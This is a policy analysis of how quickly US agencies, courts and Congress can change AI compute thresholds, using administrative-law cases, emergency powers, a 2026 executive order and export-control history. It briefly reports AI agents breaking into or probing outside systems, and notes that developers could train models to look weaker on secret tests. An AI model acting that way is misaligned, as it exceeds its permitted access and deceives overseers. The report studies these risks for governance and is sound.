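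An agency needs evidence of an emergency, even a plausible one, to justify issuing a rule before public comment. The Federal Communications Commission runs a fund that pays for captioned phone calls for people with hearing loss. By the middle of the 2012–2013 fiscal year, the fund had spent $70 million of the $128 million collected for the year. The commission tightened the rules without prior comment, warning that the money could run out. Judge Brown (2014), in *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, called this "hardly a crisis". The commission had not shown when the fund would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or whether it had reasonable alternatives, such as temporarily raising contributions. Brown also refused to defer to the commission's view that it had good cause.

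An agency that waits too long weakens its claim that it has good cause to issue a rule before public comment. Courts have rejected such claims after delays of six to eight months, and in one aviation case after two years. Neither a statutory deadline nor a shortage of staff is enough by itself, but the D.C. Circuit once accepted the two together from an office with three full-time employees and several rules to write. A new AI office might also face deadlines with a small staff.

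Courts have sometimes accepted that advance notice would defeat a rule's purpose. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, they let regulators change price controls without warning, because producers could have held back oil until a price increase or raised prices before a freeze. But the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument about natural gas projects, because construction requires long planning and the agency had no evidence that developers could speed up projects to beat stricter permit rules.

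Skipping comment now has less serious consequences for agencies that take comments later. In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), the government had issued interim rules exempting employers that objected to covering contraception, taken comments and then issued final rules. The Supreme Court treated the interim rules' request for comments as equivalent to an ordinary proposal and considered any procedural error harmless. Some lower courts had asked whether the agency kept an open mind after issuing its interim rule, but the Court found no basis for that test in the APA.

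An interim rule may also escape judicial review. In July 2025 the EPA delayed emission standards for steel mills through an interim final rule, and it issued the final version that December. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026. According to Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, the court could offer no meaningful relief even if the agency had lacked good cause. The agency had already obtained its immediate delay, and no court had ruled on whether it was entitled to one. Sorenson could still challenge the interim rule in its case after the final one appeared, because the commission had refused to pay the company for services under the interim version.

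### The 2025 direction to repeal rules at once

In April 2025 the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* told agencies to repeal unlawful rules immediately and to give, for each repeal, a brief statement of the good cause for skipping public comment. JD Supra's *Rescission of Regulations Without Notice and Comment* summarizes the reasoning that keeping a plainly unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when repeal is needed to follow Supreme Court rulings. Clark's (2025) *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* explains how agencies should check their rules against those rulings.

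If courts accepted this theory, a new administration could decide that Congress never authorized an AI threshold and repeal it without taking public comment. The threshold could then be removed as quickly as an emergency rule can create one.

Older case law is against the theory. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that whether a regulation is defective is a question worth public comment. The court has allowed an agency to skip comment when withdrawing a rule that a court had already struck down for procedural defects, but that exception is narrow.

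Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies have used the theory, so courts have had little chance to rule on it directly. The closest decisions are mixed. In 2025 a federal court in Texas rejected the government's claim that it could adopt a new reading of a statute without public comment. A Massachusetts court held that a presidential order was not a sufficient explanation for pausing wind energy permits. But in 2026 the D.C. Circuit excused an agency's thin explanation for changing its position, because the court agreed with the new legal reading and thought that reading left the agency no discretion. An agency could argue that public comment would be equally pointless in such a case.

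Courts have also split over other attempts to skip comment. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that a judge struck down a $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visa applications, partly because the government had not taken comments, but another court had upheld the fee. In a case about immigration appeals, a court refused to treat changes as mere internal procedure when they would make many people lose automatically.

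Overall, the administration does not appear to skip public comment unusually often. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010 were higher, although the two counts may classify rules differently. However, the administration is reading the exceptions more broadly than before.

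### Lowering an AI threshold overnight

Suppose developers above a threshold of 10^26 training operations must let the government test each model before release. A government laboratory then finds that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Two weeks later the agency issues an interim final rule that lowers the threshold to 10^25, effective immediately, and a newly covered developer sues.

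The agency's weakest argument is that comment was unnecessary. It could point out that it changed only one number, perhaps by a published method. But the EPA lost with much the same argument in *Mack Trucks*, and companies with new duties would have an interest in the change. The argument would be stronger if the statute dictated both when the threshold must change and what the new figure must be, since the agency would then have no discretion.

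Impracticability is a much better ground for skipping public comment. The laboratory has documented a specific danger, whereas the communications commission only speculated about one. Even the 74-day minimum for notice and comment might be too long. If the agency took two months to prepare its emergency rule, as the health department did, task horizons would grow by about 40% in that time at METR's recent rate, far less than during a typical rulemaking.

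The developer would reply with the questions from *Sorenson*. A laboratory result shows what a model can do, but not that anyone is about to use it in an attack. If the dangerous model is already public, testing later models before release will not contain it. The agency would therefore need evidence that similar models were likely to come out before a comment period could end. It would also have to explain why it could not have asked developers to delay those releases, or written a narrower rule.

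The agency could invoke the public-interest ground by arguing that advance notice would make developers release their models early to avoid the tests. ACUS lists the risk that notice would defeat a rule's purpose among the recurring reasons for using good cause. This case looks more like the oil price example than the gas project one, because a company can release a finished model in a day. The argument would be weaker if the duty applied before training, since a large training run takes months and is hard to bring forward. Either way, a court would want evidence that developers were likely to rush.

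The developer's best objection is that AI capabilities have grown for years along a published trend, and steady, predicted progress is not an emergency. When the D.C. Circuit has accepted economic disruption as good cause for skipping comment, it has stressed that unforeseen court decisions forced the agency to act quickly. An AI agency that cited only the trend would probably lose, because the same argument would justify skipping comment on every update.

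But a danger can be predictable in general and still be urgent when it arrives. The surge in *Biden v. Missouri*, for example, was expected. A regulator also can't use a trend in task horizons to predict the month in which a model trained below the threshold will learn to break into hardened networks. An agency that acted on a new and specific test result would have a good chance of winning in court.

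An agency would be less likely to win a court challenge to an emergency rule if it had ignored earlier warnings. The UK AI Security Institute's first warning came eight months before its report that models had beaten its hardest network. A US agency that did nothing after the warning and claimed an emergency after the report would have waited as long as agencies that lost in court. It also would have had time for a fast notice-and-comment rule. It would be safer for the agency to propose a lower threshold at the first serious warning and save the emergency rule for a danger that arrives before the ordinary rule is finished.

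If the agency did issue an interim rule, it should take comments and finish the final rule quickly. Under *Little Sisters*, doing so would protect the final threshold from most challenges over the missing comment period, although a developer that had paid a penalty under the interim rule might still have a valid claim. A court could also suspend or vacate the interim rule before the agency finished the final one.

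The good-cause exception would be even less useful for raising a threshold to exclude ordinary models. The agency would be acting to reduce compliance costs, and the court in *Mack Trucks* held that such costs are not an emergency.

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by authorizing interim final rules for threshold changes without requiring good cause. The Congressional Research Service advises stating this explicitly in the statute, since courts have struggled to decide whether vaguer statutes override the APA. Congress could also stop interim thresholds from becoming permanent by default. A bill from the 2023–2024 Congress would have made emergency interim rules expire within 180 days unless the agency began an ordinary rulemaking to replace them.

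## Emergency powers, orders and informal agreements

A regulator with the power to order a developer to stop may not need to change the threshold when it finds a dangerous model. Such an order can take effect within days, but it applies to one model and leaves the general threshold unchanged.

### Rules and orders

A rule applies to a class of companies, including companies that don't exist yet, and mostly governs what they do in the future. An order decides a named party's case. The APA requires public comment only for rules. A company facing an order usually gets notice of the case against it and a chance to answer, which takes much less time than public comment.

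Agencies can develop policy through a series of orders, and a company that sees a competitor lose a case will often change its own behavior. But in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), most of the justices agreed that the National Labor Relations Board should not have used a case against one employer to announce a duty that applied only to later cases. An AI agency would face the same objection if it tried to use an order against one developer to lower its threshold for everyone.

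Some emergency powers let an agency bind a whole class quickly, while others apply only to a named party. The table compares two existing class-wide powers, held by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), with a proposed power that would apply only to a named party.

| Power | Who is bound | Test | Earliest effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
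| OSHA emergency temporary standard | Every employer in the class it describes | Workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary | On publication | Six months to issue a permanent standard |
| DEA temporary scheduling | Everyone | Necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety" | 30 days after notice | Two years, plus one if permanent scheduling is under way |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) | One developer, its affiliates and those working with them | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | On delivery to the developer | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |

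### Workplace emergencies

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets OSHA issue an emergency standard without first taking public comment if workers face grave danger from a toxic substance or a new hazard. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one.

OSHA had used this power only nine times before the COVID-19 pandemic. Six of the nine standards faced court challenges, and only one of the six survived in full. After a federal appeals court rejected its emergency standard for asbestos in 1984, OSHA issued no more emergency standards until 2021.

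The best-known case is the vaccine-or-test standard. Joe Biden announced it on 9 September 2021, and OSHA published it on 5 November, 57 days later. It required employers with at least 100 workers to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests and masks, and it covered about 84 million people. One appeals court suspended it almost immediately, and another reinstated it in December. The Supreme Court stayed it in *NFIB v. OSHA* on 13 January 2022, three days after OSHA had planned to start enforcing it.

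The Court reasoned that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not over risks that people also face at home and at sporting events, and that a measure this large needed clearer authority. It did not deny that COVID-19 was dangerous. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court allowed the vaccine rule for health facilities. An urgent danger therefore still required a statute that clearly covered the measure. An AI agency relying on an old, general safety law could lose for the same reason, even with excellent evidence that a model is dangerous.

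The six-month limit also caused problems. OSHA issued a separate COVID-19 standard for healthcare in June 2021, could not finish the permanent version in time, and withdrew most of the emergency standard that December. The agency's economically significant rules have taken more than 12 years on average, so the delay was unsurprising. If Congress gave an AI regulator the same power and time limit, a lowered threshold could return to its old level before the permanent rule was ready.

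### Drugs redesigned to escape the law

Drug regulation offers the closest parallel to a threshold that developers can get around. The Controlled Substances Act bans or restricts listed substances, but a chemist can change a listed molecule slightly and produce an unlisted drug with similar effects. A 1986 law treats some of these analogues as illegal anyway, but prosecutors must show in each case that the new drug is substantially similar to a listed one.

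Since 1984 the government has also been able to place a drug temporarily in Schedule I, the strictest list. The DEA publishes a notice, waits at least 30 days and then issues an order. It considers only three of the eight factors that normally govern scheduling, and those three concern abuse and public health risk. It does not have to wait for the health department's full scientific evaluation. The statute calls this an "order", but it binds everyone, so in practice it is a fast rule.

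At first the DEA banned versions of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, one at a time, and sellers moved on to new ones. In December 2017 it gave notice that it would control the whole family at once. Its order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018, and banned substances whose molecules differed from fentanyl's in specified ways, including substances that nobody had yet made. At the rate METR has recently measured, AI task horizons would grow by about a quarter in 39 days.

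Congress took nearly seven and a half years after the DEA's order to make the ban permanent. It extended the two-year order when it was due to expire in February 2020, then kept passing short extensions until the HALT Fentanyl Act permanently placed the class in Schedule I in July 2025. This supports the claim that agencies are faster than legislatures. But Congress acted in time whenever the ban was about to expire, so an expiry date in a statute can push a slow legislature to act.

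The 30-day wait is a minimum, and the DEA sometimes takes much longer. It gave notice in December 2021 that it would control seven nitazenes, another family of opioids, and issued the order about four months later, in April 2022. That is long enough for AI task horizons to double. The DEA also has to notice a drug first, often through seizures and overdose deaths, and an AI regulator shouldn't wait for comparable evidence of harm.

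The fentanyl order's main advantage over earlier ones was its broad definition. Sellers could no longer evade it by making one of the listed changes to the molecule, so the DEA did not have to keep updating its list of fentanyl variants. But the order covered substances by their chemical structure, regardless of effect. Researchers objected that the class could include harmless compounds and even possible antidotes, and that Schedule I makes them hard to study. The order also did not cover nitazenes, opioids with a different structure. A compute threshold can likewise cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, because it is based on how developers made them rather than what they can do.

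Litigation is another reason not to expect an AI agency to match the DEA's speed. The statute bars direct court review of temporary scheduling orders, although the Supreme Court noted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a person charged with a crime can challenge the order as a defense. The people most affected are mostly illegal sellers, who rarely sue. Frontier developers are rich companies with good lawyers, and Congress would have to decide how far to limit their access to the courts.

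### Stopping one model under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

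The warning might come from an outside assessor. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organizations, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect on delivery. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

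If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional order was in force, and since that order would lapse on day 45, the Secretary would have five days to do so. The final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

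Until the final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., would then hear the case, with appeals going to the D.C. Circuit. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These powers are quick and fairly hard to evade. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, an order would cover altered copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It could also be narrow, for example by restricting one kind of user or requiring a particular safeguard. Since the bill itself defines the danger, the power looks less vulnerable to the objection that defeated OSHA's vaccine standard.

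But a section 8 order cannot change a general threshold. It must name the developer and the model, and describe the conduct that creates the danger. A competitor with an equally dangerous model would have no new duty until the Secretary issued an order against it too. Each order would also expire, while a threshold stays in force until someone changes it.

An outdated threshold would limit even the emergency power. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and section 8 covers only frontier models and their modified or derived versions. If an independently developed model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could break into well-defended networks, the Secretary could not suspend it under section 8. Officials could not lower the threshold, so closing this gap would require an act of Congress. The simplest fix would be to define the emergency power by the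 danger a model poses, without a compute threshold.

Anthropic has circulated a more cautious draft bill, under which Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This would better protect developers from a mistaken or political decision, but persuading a judge would delay the government's response. Section 8 puts the hearing and the court case after the order, which makes more sense if a release could do damage within days.

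### A threshold set by executive order

In 2026 the White House set a threshold for advanced AI without a new statute or a rulemaking. The effort began after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning with concerns that a voluntary review could become licensing.

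On 2 June, Trump signed a version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met the 1 August deadline. The process took about four months from Anthropic's announcement, less time than many agencies spend preparing a proposal.

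This threshold is based on capability rather than computation. It should be easy to update because the executive order requires no public comment or waiting period, so in principle the NSA could change it in a day. However, it covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, and it is voluntary, so it imposes no duties on developers.

The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration would have needed statutory authority to create such a system anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Staffing could also be a problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent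 three-month period in which companies released six models. At that pace, 30-day reviews would mean testing about two models at a time.

Outsiders can't judge how well the framework handles any of this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, and that the framework does not restrict open models after their release. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only the participating companies know the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know. The test questions should stay secret because developers could train their models to look weaker on them, but that doesn't explain why the framework's general terms are secret too.

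### The June letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it could also compel a company to act. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut both models down for every customer. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

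The department acted because of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a statement by Anthropic that MLex (2026) published. It used its export powers within three days of the release, without an AI statute, a new threshold or public comment.

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received clearance for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need the government's permission in practice, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. But it is hard to call a request purely voluntary when the official making it can shut down the product.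 Discretion lets the government act quickly, but it also makes it hard for developers to know in advance what they must do, and for anyone to check that competitors get equal treatment.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict this discretion by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still try to justify a similar letter on other grounds, such as the risk that a foreign rival could obtain a model.

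### The September accord

In the month before the accord of 29 September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House and the companies therefore reached their agreement while binding legislation was stalled.

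The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page agreement with Trump. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. These controls could improve safety without a threshold to determine which companies are covered, because the signatories are already identified. However, a new company with an equally capable model would not have made these commitments.

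Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though it mentions possible future laws or regulations.

The companies settled the practical details only in early December, after signing the accord. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, three months after the accord, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Missing those dates would break a promise but would not in itself break the law. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to show that the company misled consumers, not merely that its model was dangerous.

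Neither the accord nor the executive order is likely to outlast the political support behind it. Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

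## Computing thresholds in export controls

For more than 30 years the federal government has set numerical limits on the computing power that companies may sell to rivals such as China and Russia. These limits are the closest precedent for an AI compute threshold. Officials can change them without first taking public comment, and have sometimes raised a limit overnight, but they have taken a year or more to close well-known loopholes.

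### Two exemptions from the usual procedure

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" from its rulemaking section. An agency can use this exemption without an emergency.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives export controls a second and clearer exemption. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts work under that Act from the APA's rulemaking steps and court review provisions. Before changing the regulations, the President must notify two congressional committees and explain why, but the section sets no waiting period. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the regulations.

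ACUS has long thought the APA exemption too broad. It recommended that Congress narrow the exemption and urged agencies to take comments on exempt rules where appropriate.

A threshold that decides which American developers must publish safety plans would be hard to describe as a foreign affairs function. A limit on exporting AI models would fit that description much better. To give a domestic threshold the same exemption, Congress would probably have to write one into the AI statute.

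### The supercomputer limits

In 1992 a computer needed an export license if it could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress.

From 1996, the computing limits depended on the destination country. The third of four tiers included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and most of the argument was about that tier's limits.

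| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers covered |
|---|---:|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General limit |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

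The tier 3 limit rose 27-fold between October 1995 and January 2002, doubling about every 16 months on average. But it stayed the same for the first 45 months and then rose in five steps over the next 30 months.

Politics probably caused the long pause, which notice and comment can't explain. During those years, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules, and an American computer turned up at a Chinese military institute. These incidents made it politically harder to propose selling faster computers to both countries.

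The later burst of increases is good evidence that agencies can update rules quickly. From July 1999, the export control limit doubled roughly every seven and a half months. An AI regulator that raised a compute threshold each time the largest training run doubled would need to act about every five months, which is not much more often.

Officials also tried to anticipate the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that in August 2000 they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. They tripled the limit less than five months later.

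### The limit that Congress wrote into law

Congress added its own threshold in November 1997, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within 10 days, the sale needed a license. The President could raise the threshold, but the change took effect only six months after he sent Congress a written justification.

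The license and notification limits therefore moved at different speeds. In July 1999 the license limit for civilian buyers rose immediately, but the notification limit and the license limit for military buyers could not rise until early 2000. By October 1999, single processors from Motorola and AMD already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). In August 2000 the license limit again rose immediately, with the notification limit due to follow in February 2001.

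The 2,000 figure had been law for 20 months before the President proposed to change it, so the six-month wait was not the longest part of the delay.

In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days, and the January 2002 threshold increase took effect after 62 days. The FRONTIER Act would require a wait of at least 180 days for threshold changes, roughly the same period that Congress abandoned within three years of adopting it.

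Removing the statutory limit proved harder than changing it. In January 2001, Bill Clinton recommended that the next administration seek repeal, but the House voted it down 217 to 207 in May 2003. The requirement had become a burden on the government too. In January 2002, a Commerce official described a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of them no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

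### A fast number in the wrong unit

GAO found that by 2000, government experts and the computer industry agreed MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a license. The measure depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored much else that affects performance. It also applied to single machines, although a buyer could link many ordinary ones into a cluster. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Fifteen months later, the government set its limit for a single machine at 28,000 MTOPS.

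The limit still had some effect, because clusters were harder to run than to build. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that without a vendor's software, cluster operators had to do much of the work by hand. But officials revised the limit quickly partly because they did little analysis, and nobody had measured how much protection remained. The President's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit, and the Defense Department office responsible told GAO it lacked the resources for its own study.

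In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. McLoughlin and Fergusson noted that the United States might need Congress's approval to adopt it, because the 1997 act used MTOPS.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses this history to argue that regulators must be able to update definitions quickly, but drawing only that lesson would be a mistake.

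The executive branch kept updating the threshold, at least after 1999, but replacing the unit of measurement took ten years. An AI regulator with power to change only the number of training operations could face the same problem.

### Chips designed to fit the limit

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, BIS had received information from the National Security Council that January and started drafting in the spring. Nine months is very quick for a federal rule, but at the recent rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost fivefold in that time.

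The 2022 limit combined a chip's computing speed with the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data more slowly, which it could sell to China without a license. On 17 October 2023 BIS released a new definition that dropped the data exchange test, and the definition took effect a month later. Chinese companies therefore had about a year to buy the redesigned chip.

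One commenter on the 2022 rule suggested giving companies more time to prepare for future rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key equipment. Chinese buyers had twice that long to buy the A800.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. The government did not require a license for it until April 2025, and within months agreed to allow sales again.

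BIS brought the 2022 rule into force sooner by not taking comments first, but its staff then spent part of the year before the 2023 rules dealing with comments while also trying to close the loophole. The 2022 rule drew 43 comments on 78 topics, and BIS answered them when it issued the 2023 rules. It published further answers and corrections in April 2024.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Most countries would get a fixed allocation equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers in a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

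Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. In practice, this ended the 10^26 limit on weights before companies had to follow it.

In May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). BIS did not formally remove most of the diffusion rule until November 2026, 18 months after it had stopped enforcing it. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that an attempt at a replacement was withdrawn in the meantime and that the war in Iran had taken up senior officials' attention.

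The hurried withdrawal also left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed licenses. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that they did. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the year before the guidance as one in which the administration "left the door open", though NTD could not establish how many chips were exported in that time. BIS may be right about the law, but a requirement that exporters believe has lapsed will not stop many sales. BIS could have published its guidance at any point in those 12 months.

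### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company does not need to import a chip if it can use one in a Malaysian data center over the internet. BIS knew about this problem by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on cloud computing services. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill meant to close the gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips destined for data centers that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites.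 This time, the drafters used the definition to address the clustering problem of the 1990s.

The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The table shows how long three gaps stayed open after officials knew, or could easily have known, about them. The last column uses METR's recent doubling time of four months.

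| Gap | Opened or known | Closed | Delay | Growth in AI task horizons |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A800 chip | November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 months | 8 times |
| Doubt about foreign subsidiaries | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months | 8 times |
| Remote access | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 months | About 600 times |

### What remains slow

In these cases, noticing the problem was easier than responding to it. Nvidia publicly announced the A800, and BIS raised the cloud question itself. An AI regulator might have less warning, because a developer who finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computation does not need to disclose it.

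Agreement inside the government takes longer. The chip rules are exempt from public comment but not from White House review, and the Office of Management and Budget sent the 2022 and 2023 rules to six other departments. Control over a rule can also move outside the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other governments can also add time. BIS adopted a Wassenaar change to the computer limits in December 2003, a year after the member countries agreed on it.

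Industry pressure seems to affect both the direction and the timing of revisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The rule allowing these sales took effect about a month later, on 15 January 2026. The MTOPS limits also moved quickly when computer companies wanted the change. Lobbying can't explain the whole difference in speed between loosening and tightening, because tighter rules are harder to draft when the agency has to anticipate the next workaround. But the remote-access rule took three years, and it appeared 18 days after the New York Times reported that US officials considered a former executive of a large Nvidia customer to be a Chinese intelligence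 asset. Officials had probably drafted much of the rule already, and the scandal gave them a stronger reason to issue it.

Speed has also left companies unsure what the rules require. One commenter told BIS that the agency had not seemed ready to explain the 2022 rule shortly after publishing it. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Chinese AI chips could break the law. A month later, a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) said companies could not tell whether routine transactions were violations. Many do not know whether a customer uses such chips. BIS agrees that consulting industry first can reduce unintended consequences, but says it sometimes has to act before it can consult fully.

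Companies have few formal ways to challenge an export rule because they get no comment period beforehand and cannot bring an ordinary APA lawsuit afterwards. This protects revisions from court delays but makes private access to the White House more valuable. A similar exemption for AI thresholds would give the largest developers, who already have that access, an advantage over smaller companies and safety groups that rely on public comment.

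## Delay and reversal in the courts

A lawsuit delays a new AI threshold only if a court suspends it or sets it aside, and most federal rules never face a challenge. But a court that intervenes can delay a rule for years. Costly rules that apply to companies with good lawyers are the most likely to be challenged.

### How a court stops a rule

The APA provides two of the remedies. Section 705 lets a court postpone, or "stay", a rule's effective date while it considers the case. Section 706 tells courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" rules that break the law, and courts have long treated this as a power to vacate them. An injunction leaves the rule in place but forbids officials to enforce it.

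| Remedy | When the court acts | Effect on a newly lowered AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 stay | Before deciding the case | The old threshold applies until the case ends |
| Preliminary injunction | Before deciding the case | The agency cannot enforce the new threshold against the developers that sued |
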